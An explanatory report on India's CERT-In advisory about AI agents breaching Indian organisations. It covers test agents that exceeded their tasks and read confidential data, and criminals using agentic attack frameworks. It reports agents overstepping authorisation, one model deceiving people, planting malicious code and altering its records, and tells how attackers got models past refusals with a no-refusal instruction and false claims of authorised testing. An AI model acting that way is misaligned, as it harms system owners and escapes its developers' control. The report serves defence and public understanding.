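# Criminal use of agentic AI tools against Indian systems: CERT-In's advisory of October 2026

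## What CERT-In is and what it published on October 15

On the night of Thursday, October 15, 2026, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), India's national agency for cybersecurity incidents, published an advisory about break-ins by AI agents. CERT-In said some of the agents were being tested by AI developers when they went beyond their assigned tasks and got into the live systems of Indian organisations. Others were freely available tools that criminals used to make money.

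The advisory, numbered CIAD-2026-0049 and titled *AI Agents as Attack Vectors*, appears among CERT-In's *Advisories* with the severity rating "Critical". It was India's first official account of this kind, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). Goswamy (2026), in *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India’s Cyberspace*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the incident the first that India has disclosed in which an AI agent, and no human, carried out the attack. Earlier cases may well have gone unnoticed, since the organisations that the test agents entered had noticed nothing.

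### The agency and its powers

CERT-In dates from 2004 and is part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Under section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000, it collects and analyses reports of cyber incidents, warns the public and coordinates the response. Its CSIRT-Fin team does the same work for banks, insurers and other financial firms. *CERT-In* (2026), an explainer from the government's Press Information Bureau, reports that the agency handled more than 2.94 million incidents in 2025 and issued 1,530 alerts, 390 vulnerability notes and 65 advisories. *Mapping India's Cybersecurity Administration in 2025* (Bharadwaj, 2025) gives 1.3 million incidents for 2022 and 1.5 million for 2023, though such counts rise with better reporting as well as with more attacks.

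Advisories are fairly routine for CERT-In. It issued more than one a week in 2025, and judging by its serial number, the October advisory was the forty-ninth of 2026.

CERT-In has no enforcement or investigative functions of its own, as Bharadwaj notes. In September 2024 the government amended the rules that divide work among ministries, and gave cybersecurity to CERT-In's ministry and cyber crime to the Ministry of Home Affairs. The Home Ministry acts through the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), which gathers evidence and supports investigations. In practice the two roles overlap a little, since the Press Information Bureau lists forensic help to law enforcement among CERT-In's tasks. Still, readers can expect CERT-In to explain how a break-in worked and how to prevent the next one, rather than to name suspects or bring charges.

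The kind of document CERT-In issues determines what it can require of a company. JSA (2026), an Indian law firm, traces CERT-In's power to issue directions, guidelines and advisories to subsections (4)(e) and (6) of section 70B. In an advisory, CERT-In explains a threat and recommends measures, and a company does not break the law merely by ignoring them. A direction is binding, and the Act makes failure to comply an offence. In April 2022, for example, CERT-In directed organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours of detecting them. That duty still applies to any Indian firm that finds an AI agent in its systems, whether or not it follows the October advisory. But because the six hours start at detection, the rule does little against intrusions that nobody notices.

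The "Critical" rating conveys how serious and urgent CERT-In thinks the threat is. It ranks above "high", the rating CERT-In had given to a warning about AI in April. CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), a guide for defenders from May, uses the same order and gives critical flaws shorter repair times than high-severity ones. The rating does not make the advisory's recommendations mandatory, and it does not measure the damage done.

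### Four terms

CERT-In defines an AI agent as software that can plan work, issue commands, use tools and act on the internet by itself for long stretches. The Australian Cyber Security Centre contrasts this with generative AI, which produces text, images or audio for a person to use. Agentic AI adds connections to other software, so it can also take actions. A chatbot asked about getting to Chennai will list some trains. An agent with access to the booking site and a payment card will try to buy a ticket and, if the train is full, book a different one without asking. This is usually what the traveller wanted, but when it isn't, the agent has done something nobody authorised.

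A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is asking for access. A hotel key card is one example. It opens the lock for whoever holds it, even a thief, and the hotel's records show an ordinary entry. In Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026), Rajesh Chhabra of the security firm Acronis gave a similar reason why intrusions by AI agents can go unnoticed: an intruder with a leaked credential or an overly broad permission reaches the data without setting off an alarm.

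Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Attacking without permission is a crime, but it may involve the same tools, so programs like those security professionals use could turn up in a criminal campaign.

Threat hunting is the search for attackers before anyone has reported them. In its May blueprint, CERT-In recommended that organisations hunt through their own networks. Its own search was wider and found criminals' tools running on infrastructure in several countries.

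### The advisory from beginning to end

CERT-In divided the advisory into a description, categories of incident, observations and recommendations. In the description, it defined an AI agent, introduced the two kinds of incident, and listed three ways it had learned of them: voluntary disclosures by AI developers, forensic analysis of suspicious activity, and its own threat hunting.

A developer that reviews its own test records can reconstruct what its agent did in detail that few outsiders could match. But it also decides whether to report what it finds, and we don't know how many developers had something to report and kept quiet. CERT-In published rather little of what it was told. According to The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026), CERT-In did not name the developers, their models or the organisations, or say how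 many companies reported and how many organisations were affected. It also did not say whether anyone had copied or kept the data, or whether the affected organisations now know about the access.

Forensic analysis means working backwards from the traces an intruder leaves, such as log entries and altered files. CERT-In listed it as a source but credited its first category of incidents to the disclosures and its second to threat hunting, so it is unclear which findings rest on forensic work. The figures on the speed of the criminal attacks probably do, because timing a break-in from first access to final damage normally requires records from the victim's side.

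CERT-In placed the test agents in the category of voluntary disclosures. These were AI agents that a developer was running for research or evaluation when they reached a real organisation's systems. They read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in through credentials and connection settings exposed in application configuration and public code repositories (online stores of program code that anyone can read), and through cloud accounts with excessive permissions.

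CERT-In listed a financially motivated campaign against Indian entities under threat hunting. The attackers used what CERT-In calls "AI-native offensive-security frameworks", which are ready-made programs that let AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in. CERT-In added that people keep misusing and rebranding these programs, and took the large number of installations as a sign that these capabilities are now widely available.

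Business Standard reported that most of the targeted companies did not know of the breach. CERT-In went further about the disclosed cases, writing that none of the affected organisations had detected the access and that all of them learned of it from the developer. In its description, CERT-In also wrote that the affected organisations could not detect the intrusions on their own, without separating the disclosed cases from the criminal campaign. That statement is hard to apply to the whole criminal campaign, because CERT-In reported that attackers returned within days, and at larger scale, to victims that had only partly fixed the problems. Those victims must have learned of the intrusions somehow, perhaps from CERT-In or from the damage itself.

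CERT-In then made two main observations. The first was that agentic tools cut the time between first access and final impact in the criminal campaign from days to a few hours. The second was that the weaknesses in all the recent incidents were conventional, including credentials left in code, old test interfaces still open to the internet, unpatched software and logins without a second check. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) also described the gaps that both kinds of attacker used as old and well known.

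The recommendations follow from that. They add to the baseline in the May blueprint and begin with a search for exposed credentials. The Hacker News reported that CERT-In did not publish any indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other organisations can use to check whether the same intruder has broken into their systems. Without them, a company can look for the weaknesses CERT-In listed, but it has no quick way to tell whether these attackers have already exploited those weaknesses.

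### The warnings of April and May

CERT-In had published on the subject twice in the spring. CyberPeace's *Frontier AI and Cyber Risk* lists the first publication in its references as advisory CIAD-2026-0020, *Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks*, dated April 26, 2026. "Frontier AI" means the most capable current models, and Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026) gave Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as examples. According to that report, CERT-In warned that such models could find software flaws, including ones unknown to the software's makers, write code to exploit them, scout targets and run multi-stage attacks with little or no human help. It also warned that they could automatically collect credentials and write convincing phishing messages in several languages.

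CERT-In was worried in April partly because AI could let people with less skill carry out attacks. It also expected hacking to become faster and cheaper, as Outlook Business' *AI Cyber Risks Surge* reported. CERT-In told organisations to fix critical flaws within 24 hours, saying that attackers with AI could exploit a flaw only hours after its discovery.

The blueprint followed on May 25. It runs to 38 pages and covers everything from board oversight to backups, but its most concrete passage is a table of repair times:

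| Kind of flaw | Time to repair or contain it |
|---|---|
| Attackers already exploit it, and it affects internet-facing and most valuable systems | 12 hours, where feasible |
| Critical, and exposed to the outside | 1 day |
| Attackers already exploit it, on internal systems | 1 day, unless other documented safeguards are in place |
| Critical, on high-value internal systems | 3 days |
| High severity | 5 days |

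CERT-In labelled these times "indicative" and wrote that organisations "are encouraged" to carry out the recommendations according to their own risks, so the term "deadlines", which people often use for them, is a bit too strong. The only firm deadline in the blueprint is the six hours for reporting an incident, which comes from the earlier direction.

Both spring texts dealt mainly with what could happen. In May CERT-In wrote that agentic systems increased "the potential" for partly or fully automated operations, and that AI tools might let untrained people launch sophisticated attacks. On October 9 it warned lenders and payment firms about thefts that may have involved AI-assisted tools. On October 15 it reported incidents in which an AI agent was the attacker.

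The October incidents differed somewhat from the threat CERT-In had stressed in April, which was that a model could discover new flaws faster than anyone could patch them. In the disclosed cases, the agents mostly used exposed keys. CERT-In's blueprint had also covered weak credentials, and its October list includes unpatched software, so the advice on repair times was still useful. But patching doesn't secure a leaked key, which somebody has to find, cancel and replace. In the disclosed cases, the agents found the same exposed credential more than once and reused it in separate operations.

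## How the advisory separates two kinds of AI attacker

In the subtitle of its October 15 advisory, CERT-In listed "Unauthorized Access by Agents under Evaluation" separately from "Misuse of Open-Source Agentic AI Tools". Much of the distinction is in this wording, because misuse requires a person, while unauthorised access requires only that something got in without permission.

### Test agents in live systems

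CERT-In received what it called "multiple voluntary disclosures", apparently from more than one company that develops AI models. It gave no dates for the disclosures beyond calling them recent, and did not say which industries the affected organisations were in.

The providers reported that, during research and evaluation on the internet, their models had reached live systems, which Indian organisations use for their actual work. Developers can run many tests in a closed environment with invented companies and data, where a badly behaved agent does no harm to outsiders. CERT-In did not explain whether the developers had meant to connect these agents to the internet.

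The agents got in through three kinds of carelessness. The first was leaving application configuration where outsiders could read it. These settings tell a program, for example, which database to connect to and with what password. The second was leaving keys in public code repositories, which typically happens when a programmer uploads a project and forgets that one of the files contains a key. The third was giving programs cloud roles that were too broad. A cloud role is a set of permissions that a company gives to a program running on rented servers. If a program that only needs to save images can also read the customer database, so can whoever controls the program.

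None of this takes much skill to exploit. An agent looking for information could come across a key while searching and use it to help finish the job. That is a guess, because CERT-In did not describe any case from start to finish.

CERT-In explained what went wrong by saying that the models' actions "exceeded the authorization of their assigned tasks". A developer permits its agent to do certain things, while the owner of a system permits certain people to enter it. The test agents had neither permission for what they did, but only the owner's permission determines whether the access was authorised. If a developer had told its agent to read the customer records of a shop in Pune without the shop's permission, the agent would have stayed within its task, but the access would still have been unauthorised.

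CERT-In observed the test agents "re-deriving and re-using the same exposed credential in separate operations", meaning that they worked out the credential again from wherever it was exposed. An agent often starts a new run with no memory of the last one, so it may have found the same credential again by repeating the same steps.

If so, a criminal with a similar agent would probably have found the key too. Nobody cancelled the key between operations. Either the developer had not yet noticed the first use, or it had noticed and the key still worked. The second would be worse, but CERT-In did not say how far apart the operations were, and they could have taken place within one afternoon. The reuse also makes the scale of the problem harder to estimate, because several entries may trace back to one key at one organisation.

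### Attackers working for money

CERT-In wrote that the providers' models had "reached" Indian systems, but that in the criminal campaign "cyber threat actors abused" freely available attack tools, and did so deliberately. It listed reconnaissance (scouting for targets and weak points), exploitation (using a weak point to get in) and intrusions for money. The agents carried out much of this work, with tools and for a purpose that people had chosen.

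CERT-In's threat hunting found many installed copies of these tools, but some may belong to security researchers or to companies testing their own defences. CERT-In connected the tools to one financially motivated campaign against Indian entities, so the number of installations is better evidence of how easy the tools are to get than of how many criminals were attacking India.

It is less clear how the criminals got in than how the test agents did, because CERT-In gave a single list of weaknesses for all the recent incidents. *オーストラリアに続きインドでも、AIエージェントによる不正アクセスが発覚* (Deshmukh, 2026), a Japanese version of a commentary in the Indian daily The Hindu, repeats several items from the list. One is unencrypted keys for payment APIs, the interfaces that programs use to instruct other programs to move money. A thief would probably want such keys, but that is an inference from the list.

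### The two categories side by side

| | Test agents | Agents in the criminal campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agent | AI model providers, for research and evaluation | Attackers seeking money |
| Did anyone intend the intrusion? | Apparently not; the agents went beyond their tasks | Yes |
| Kind of tool | The providers' own models, which CERT-In did not name | Publicly available attack tools, some of them under new names |
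| How the agent got in | Credentials and connection settings exposed in application configuration, public code and cloud roles with too many permissions | Conventional weaknesses, which CERT-In listed for all incidents together |
| What the agent did | Read business records, including personal data and confidential material; used the same credential in separate operations | Went from first access to final impact within a few hours; attackers returned within days where repairs were incomplete |
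| How the incident came to light | The provider disclosed it after an internal review | CERT-In's own threat hunting |

The last row is important because CERT-In formally sorted the incidents by how it had learned of them, under the headings "Voluntary Disclosures" and "CERT-In's Threat Hunting". This happens to match the difference in intent, but it may not always do so.

If a developer keeps quiet about a test agent that got loose, an affected company that later discovers a strange login can't tell that it came from a test, because the evidence is in the developer's records. The company would probably report an intrusion by persons unknown. CERT-In might also find such an agent in its own threat hunting and mistake it for a criminal's. The first category therefore contains only the test intrusions that developers noticed and admitted to.

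### Disclosures abroad in 2026

Other countries had heard from AI companies in this way before India. According to The Straits Times' report on the advisory, OpenAI said in July that its models had gone rogue during testing and broken into a start-up. The start-up was Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing AI models and data.

A second OpenAI case is the closest known parallel to the Indian ones. Seth (2026) describes it in *When AI agents go rogue*, an opinion piece for the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, citing Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese. On June 18 an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent had the harmless task of finding public information about spending on medicines. When the portal did not provide this information, the agent obtained files that were not public. Australia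 opened a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for cybersecurity.

The public heard of this only about three months later. According to Deshmukh, OpenAI first reported it privately, in an email to a single government agency, and published an account only after the Hugging Face affair had forced it to investigate. OpenAI has since apologised. Nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. The case is useful for thinking about India because it shows that an agent can end up in somebody else's files while trying to look up a number.

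The Straits Times counted at least four times in 2026 that Anthropic's models had hacked external systems. These cases began differently, during cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

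*Agentic AI*, a Deccan Chronicle column (Tewari, 2026), describes another case of concealment, which Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, revealed in August. Anthropic's Mythos 5 used several fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project that the public uses. When challenged, it altered its earlier records and considered taking on a new identity.

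There is no good evidence linking the Indian cases to any of these companies. CERT-In did not link them to any named company. The Hindu's commentary, in Deshmukh's version, reports that a search of the leading AI developers' official statements found no mention of Indian systems. OpenAI's account of the Australian incident covered only Australian systems. The commentary argues that CERT-In should name the developers responsible for every incident, because otherwise people and organisations may have no way of learning that an agent had read their data.

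That is a strong argument, at least where the affected organisations don't know yet. The counterargument is that the disclosures were voluntary. If telling CERT-In leads to headlines naming the company, the next developer may say nothing, and in the disclosed cases nobody could have found out any other way. CERT-In could avoid most of this trade-off by making sure each affected organisation hears privately what happened. The advisory doesn't state whether it did so, which is one of the more important omissions.

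### Does it matter whether anyone meant it?

CERT-In opened its description by saying that in all these incidents "the attacker was an AI agent", but two sentences later it wrote of "cyber attackers" who deliberately used agentic tools. The two statements can't both be quite right about the criminal campaign. If people chose the agents and wanted the money, those people were the attackers and the agents were their tools.

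The label "attacker" fits the test agents somewhat better, because nobody at the developer seems to have wanted to read an Indian company's records. Still, somebody there started the agent, gave it a task and decided how much of the internet it could reach, and calling the agent "the attacker" leaves that person out. Goswamy made the same distinction when he wrote of an incident carried out by an AI agent "rather than a human", which describes who took the steps but not who could have prevented them.

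A targeted company may at first be unable to tell the two categories apart, because in both the intruder may use a valid credential. The company then sees only a login, perhaps at an odd hour or from an unfamiliar address. Ganesh Iyer, who heads the security firm Trellix in India, told Business Standard that companies buying AI-powered defences should ask for concrete evidence that these can recognise the misuse of a valid credential. Such a product would need to detect the misuse without knowing the intruder's motive.

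Seth describes reports in September of suspected AI agents targeting Canadian public government websites. Canada's Cyber Security Centre said it had no indication of a compromise and that its defences aimed to block malicious activity regardless of source. It could say this without determining whether the agents were part of a test or working for criminals.

The difference matters once the victim discovers the intrusion. A developer has records of what its agent did, so it can tell the victim which files the agent read, delete any copies and change the test. A thief will do none of this and may come back. A company that finds an unexplained login therefore has to assume it was a thief, and can relax a little only if a developer comes forward with the records. Even then, the company needs to cancel the exposed key, because others could find it too. Intent also matters for legal liability.

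"Intent" is ambiguous here because it could refer to the intent of several people or of the agent. In the Australian case, the task was innocent and the agent found its own way to the private files. In Anthropic's tests, somebody intended a break-in against an imaginary target, but the agent broke into a real one. In the British case, the model lied to people and covered its tracks, which we would take as good evidence of intent in a human, whatever is going on inside the model. CERT-In's first category could cover all three cases, although the developers' share of the blame looks quite different in each.

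CAPSS (2026), a paper from an Indian defence think tank, addresses blame in its discussion of a Claude incident six weeks before the advisory. It argues that a powerful AI system in a poorly bounded environment "can create harm without malicious intent". It proposes treating a test agent with internet access or working credentials like a high-risk insider, and using technical controls, not just a sentence in the agent's instructions, to separate a simulation from a real network.

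Suppose a developer runs a hacking exercise with an open internet connection, relies on telling the agent that everything is simulated, and the agent breaks into a real company. Under CERT-In's categories, this is a test agent that exceeded its task, the same as an agent that strayed despite careful precautions. The first such accident might deserve that description. After the disclosures of July and August, a developer that sets up the same test again knows what can happen, and "it exceeded its authorisation" starts to sound like an excuse. The developer still isn't a thief, but it has been reckless. CERT-In's two categories have no place for this intermediate kind of fault, which may matter most for preventing further cases.

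Some cases fit neither category. If a researcher who wants to publish the results tells an agent to probe real companies without their permission, the agent has not exceeded its task and there is no financial motive. The same is true if a spy directs the agent. CERT-In presented its categories as what it had observed and did not claim that they cover every case, so this gap is not a mistake, but it does limit how widely the categories can be applied.

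When a penetration-testing program is renamed and passed around, the program alone doesn't show which category its next use belongs in. A security firm may run it against a client that has agreed to the test, in which case there is no incident. A criminal may run the same copy against a lender. An AI developer may use it in an evaluation, and if the agent leaves the test environment, the result is a test-agent incident involving a tool that criminals also use. The table's row for the kind of tool therefore describes the cases CERT-In saw in 2026 and would be a poor test for new ones. Finding a familiar attack tool on a server is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the person running it is a criminal.

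Whether the system's owner gave permission is a better starting point than the tool or the agent's task. Access without the owner's permission is unauthorised, and the owner has to make the same repairs whoever was behind it. What those responsible intended and how careful they were matter later, in deciding whom to hold responsible and what might stop them from doing it again.

### How the press reported the advisory

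Most headlines were about the test agents. Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026) and The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) both came from the Press Trust of India, a national news agency. Their shared summary accurately described how the disclosed cases had come to light. The summary of *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission* (Kanchwala, 2026), in the Free Press Journal, also described the test agents correctly, including how they got in, but did not mention the criminals' tools.

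The emphasis could mislead a reader about the risk, though it is understandable, because software that breaks into a company by itself is more novel than a thief with a better tool. A small lender's security manager who saw only those lines might worry about laboratories in California and think less about the people trying to steal the lender's money.

A few outlets distinguished the two kinds of attacker from the start. Hindustan Times organised its explainer around the "two kinds of AI attacker". The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, introduced the criminal cases as "a second set". The Malayalam-language daily Mathrubhumi (2026) separated unauthorised access by agents from hackers with open-source tools in a one-line English summary.

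One news report blurred the two categories. In its summary, *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns* (Abdullahi, 2026), published by the trade site eSecurity Planet, put the test agents' access to confidential data next to a warning that automation can speed up the exploitation of weaknesses. Both points are true, but CERT-In's figures on speed come from the criminal campaign, and it gave no timings for the test agents. A reader could easily conclude that the test agents had moved through company networks in a few hours.

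*Black October Gets Worse* (Pereira, 2026), an article on the Indian site Sify, has "AI Attacks Hit India" in its headline and mentions the undetected reading of records in its summary. Whether a test agent's intrusion is an "attack" is the question discussed above, but the headline is hard to fault because CERT-In used "attacker" for both categories.

The most widely repeated error was Business Standard's claim that "most" of the targeted companies were unaware, when CERT-In had written "none" about the disclosed cases. The difference matters because "most" implies that a few companies did notice and could be asked what they had done right. "Targeted" is also inaccurate for the test agents, because it suggests that someone chose the victims.

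The claim about "most" companies appeared again eight days later in the summary of *Why India's Cyber Agency Is Worried About AI Agents* (Aryan, 2026), on the news site Rediff. Aryan had also written the Business Standard report, so the second article does not independently confirm the claim.

Other changes were smaller. Business Standard turned one financially motivated campaign into "campaigns", which suggests several groups or waves. It also called the providers' models "frontier" models, though CERT-In's account of the disclosed cases refers only to models, and it wrongly described CERT-In as an enforcement agency. The Straits Times reported that attackers hit incompletely repaired victims again "at greater depth", where CERT-In had written "at greater scale". Greater depth would mean that the attackers got further into the same systems. CERT-In did not specify what it meant by scale,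 which could be more systems, more agents or more money.

Hindustan Times wrote that the test agents had strayed out of "safety tests", which check whether a model does something dangerous. CERT-In's phrase, "research and evaluation", is wider. It could include an evaluation that only measures how well a model finds things on the web, where an agent has no obvious reason to break into a system. If the Indian cases came from evaluations like that, as the Australian one did, keeping hacking tests in a sealed environment would not have prevented them.

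## The open-source tools the attackers used

CERT-In's October 15 advisory on the criminal campaign mentioned publicly available attack frameworks but did not name any. CERT-In did name frameworks on November 4, in an advisory about a group it calls Crafty Falcon. Business Standard's *China-linked tools used in AI-driven cyberattacks on Indian financial firms* (2026), a Reuters report, lists them as ARTEX, PentAGI, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI. These are probably the frameworks CERT-In meant in October, since both advisories describe attackers returning to victims that had made incomplete repairs.

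### How an agentic attack tool works

An agentic attack tool is mostly the software around a language model. It runs the ordinary security programs that the model selects, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. It also records what the programs find, and usually runs several agents at once.

ARTEX connects to an outside language model such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). It contains no model of its own, so the user can swap models, and a better model improves the tool without any change to its code. The choice of model also affects who else can see the attack. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check what customers send for signs of hacking and close the accounts involved. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, so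 an attacker can run it on a rented machine, where its developer can't see how it is used.

Most of the security programs are of types that testers have used for many years. Some list the machines that answer at a company's internet addresses, and others identify the software on those machines or try passwords. CyberStrikeAI comes with more than 100 such programs, according to its page on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, as quoted in an article on longform.social. Reading the output and working out what to try next used to be the slow part, but the model now does much of this, and it can write a short program when none of the supplied ones fits. Prokerala's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026), a news agency report on the November 4 advisory, mentions platforms that write customised attack scripts and adapt malware to how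 a system responds.

The record matters because a long break-in produces far more text than a model can take into account at once. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), an investigation for the security company NorForge, explains how Cairn handles this. Each job is a project with a starting point and a goal. An agent posts every "fact" it discovers on a shared board and forms an "intent", its decision about what to do next. All the agents on the project can read the board, and a human can add hints to it. A board like this should also prevent some wasted work, perhaps including the test agents finding the same credential repeatedly.

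Cairn then runs in a loop. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes the loop using findings from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which studied one group's use of Cairn. The model reviews what it has confirmed so far, picks one action and runs it, and Cairn logs the result as a new fact. The loop continues until the model judges that it has met the goal, it runs out of options, or the operator stops it. The shortest operations took about 20 minutes and the longest more than 50 hours.

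PentAGI divides an attack among several agents. According to Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, one agent designs the whole attack and others carry out its parts. For example, a researcher agent collects information from the web and from databases of known flaws, while a developer agent writes code. Working in parallel saves time because a slow scan of one server doesn't hold up the work on another. CERT-In reported on October 15 that several agents had worked side by side for hours to days in the criminal campaign. It called this "consistent with the documented multi-agent capability of these tools". The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reported that a further advisory in mid-November described agents scouting and looking for higher access rights at the same time, and changing their methods after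 errors or blocked attempts.

### An authorised test from beginning to end

Suppose a small lender in Nagpur hires a security tester to find out whether an outsider could read its loan records. Before any AI is used, they sign a contract that makes the rest of the work legal. It lists the systems the tester may attack, the permitted hours, whom to call if something breaks, and what the tester must not do, such as sending a real payment.

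The tester then opens the tool's control panel, picks a model, enters the lender's internet domain and types the goal. The coordinating agent splits this into smaller jobs. One agent runs the programs that list the lender's servers, while another searches the web for anything the lender has made public, including code. Suppose they find a forgotten test site and a login page running old software. The coordinator assigns an agent to each. The first agent fails, records the failure and tries something else. Meanwhile, the second gets a response suggesting that the old software has a known flaw.

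One address on the list carries the lender's name but leads to a server that now belongs to a different company. The lender used to rent that server and never deleted the entry. Attacking it would mean attacking a firm that has not agreed to the test. Joensen (2026), in *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, calls this "scope drift". When his employer, the Danish firm Baldur Security, tried ARTEX on its own domain, he found that the tool quickly began reasoning about similar-looking companies outside the test. He thinks such mix-ups are very likely whenever somebody runs ARTEX or a similar tool across all the addresses under a domain. So the tester has to check the list before the agents act on it, which is difficult with a tool that people choose because it runs by itself. A tester who doesn't check may end up like the AI developers in CERT-In's disclosed cases, with an agent inside a system whose owner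 never agreed to it.

Suppose the second agent gets in and finds a key to the payment system. The goal was only to read a loan record, so the tester stops the agent there, even though using the key would make an impressive demonstration. The tester phones the lender about the key the same day, without waiting for the report.

When the model marks the goal as met, the tool may be able to draft a report. The tester repeats the important steps by hand, because a model can misclassify an error page as a success. Some findings are wrong. The tester ranks the rest by how much they could harm this lender, which depends on information the agents may not have, such as which server sends out the loans. The lender then fixes the flaws, and the tester checks the fixes and deletes any data the agents collected.

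A criminal can skip nearly all of this. The group that Unit 42 studied often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. The contract and its limits exist outside the software, and the model has no good way to check them. Zorz reports that Cairn's standard instructions already forbid the model to refuse a task, and that the group added a false claim that every job was authorised testing. The group used two Chinese families of models, Zhipu's GLM and DeepSeek, and neither refused. An honest tester would truthfully make much the same claim, so a model that refused everybody who made it would be useless for real tests. Refusals are therefore a weak barrier unless the company running the model checks its customers in some other way.

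Criminals also do some of the work themselves. In one operation that Unit 42 examined, somebody had given the agents the addresses of a company's remote-access systems, along with shared passwords for several sites. A person, or at least some earlier operation, had already gathered this information.

### Who made the four tools

A Chinese security engineer known as Autumn published ARTEX on GitHub in 2026, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). The tool's page listed its purposes as personal learning, code research and local technical verification, and included a warning not to use it for real-world testing of online systems. In October the developer said the original aim was to help enterprises and organisations test their security risks. That aim doesn't fit well with the warning, since most of the systems a company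 would want to test are online. A company could attack a private copy of its systems instead, but the warning looks more like a legal disclaimer than a guide to how people would use an automated hacking tool.

People have run ARTEX on or alongside a range of models. Joensen used GLM-5.3. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that a person who attacked South Korean banks with ARTEX also used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and one American model, Grok 4.6. Lee's source is CrowdStrike, the US security company that investigated those attacks.

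Less is known about PentAGI. Digital Today calls it a fully autonomous "red-team" tool, meaning one that plays the attacker to test defences, and reports that more than 8,200 GitHub users had starred (roughly, bookmarked) it. The article builds on a March 20 post by the software engineer Guri Singh, who compared PentAGI's agents to the staff of a real security company. Singh publicised the tool, but the news coverage leaves it unclear who published it, when the first version came out and which models it accepts.

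Cairn's publisher and release date are equally unclear. Snorre argues that Cairn, usually described as an autonomous penetration-testing engine, is a general problem solver that works step by step from a starting point towards a defined goal, and that hacking is one of its uses. He may be right about the design, but Cairn's standing instruction never to refuse suggests that its makers expected tasks a model might refuse. The group Unit 42 described ran 13 operations on GLM 5.2, eight on DeepSeek V4 Flash and four on DeepSeek V4 Pro. In another campaign, the attacker combined Cairn with DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code, according to InternetUA's *Хакери атакували індійські фінансові установи за допомогою китайського ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

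CyberStrikeAI's makers advertise it as covering "the whole kill chain", meaning every stage of an attack from scouting to the final goal. Users can assign its agents predefined security roles. The article on longform.social connects the tool to an attacker who broke into hundreds of Fortinet firewalls. It also cites the security company Team Cymru, whose researchers believe that CyberStrikeAI's developer has "some ties" to the Chinese government. That phrase could mean anything from a government job to a prize in a state-run competition.

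Reuters wrote that security researchers had linked "at least two" of the four tools to China, without saying which two. ARTEX is clearly one, and the other is probably CyberStrikeAI. The evidence about Cairn concerns some of its users. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the group it studied was collecting intelligence for purposes linked to China. The busiest group that Snorre found also worked in Chinese but apparently wanted money. There seems to be no comparable finding about PentAGI.

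None of this shows where Crafty Falcon is based. CERT-In did not say where the group operates or call the attacks state-sponsored. A free tool's country of origin is poor evidence of who is using it. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker in the South Korean case was probably a Chinese speaker, citing the Chinese origin of ARTEX and instructions written in Chinese. The instructions are much better evidence than the tool's origin. In Joensen's experiment, a Danish firm ran a Chinese tool on a Chinese model against a Danish website, and an investigator who relied on the software alone would have looked for the source in Asia rather than Europe. InternetUA reported in its headline that hackers had attacked Indian financial institutions with "Chinese AI". This went further than Reuters, which had linked the tools to China but did not mention which models Crafty Falcon used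 with them.

### Copies, new names and counts

Anyone can read, copy and change the code of open-source software. The rebranding that CERT-In reported on October 15 is therefore easy, and one person can change the name and look of a control panel in an afternoon. CERT-In didn't give examples of the rebranding or explain why it was done. A seller might want to pass the tool off as original work, or an attacker might want to hide it from people who scan the internet for known panels.

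Some users modify the tools as well as renaming them. The group Unit 42 described ran its own version of Cairn, with a package of extra attack skills that the public project lacks. A list of four names will therefore go out of date fairly quickly. The list is also little use for searching a victim's logs, because the tool runs on the attacker's server and the victim sees only the requests and logins that come from it. The names mainly help threat hunters, who look for the servers.

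CERT-In found a large number of deployments, or installed copies, in several countries, but the number of attacks could be much higher or lower. *Artex AI attack consoles* (Alum, 2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet and catalogues the systems that respond, found 1,465 exposed ARTEX consoles. Many of them ran on rented servers set up from templates. One customer can start dozens of such servers with hardly more work than starting one, so far fewer than 1,465 people may be behind those consoles.

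Snorre found more than 20 Cairn panels that were probably malicious, after excluding those that were empty, needed a password, or seemed to belong to demonstrations or legitimate testers. Fourteen of these likely belonged to a single group, which had loaded them with over 1,100 attack projects, or about 80 per panel. A project is an attempt and may fail. The group Unit 42 studied ran 25 operations from a server in Hong Kong, which would count as one deployment. It targeted at least 19 organisations and got access or data at 10 of them.

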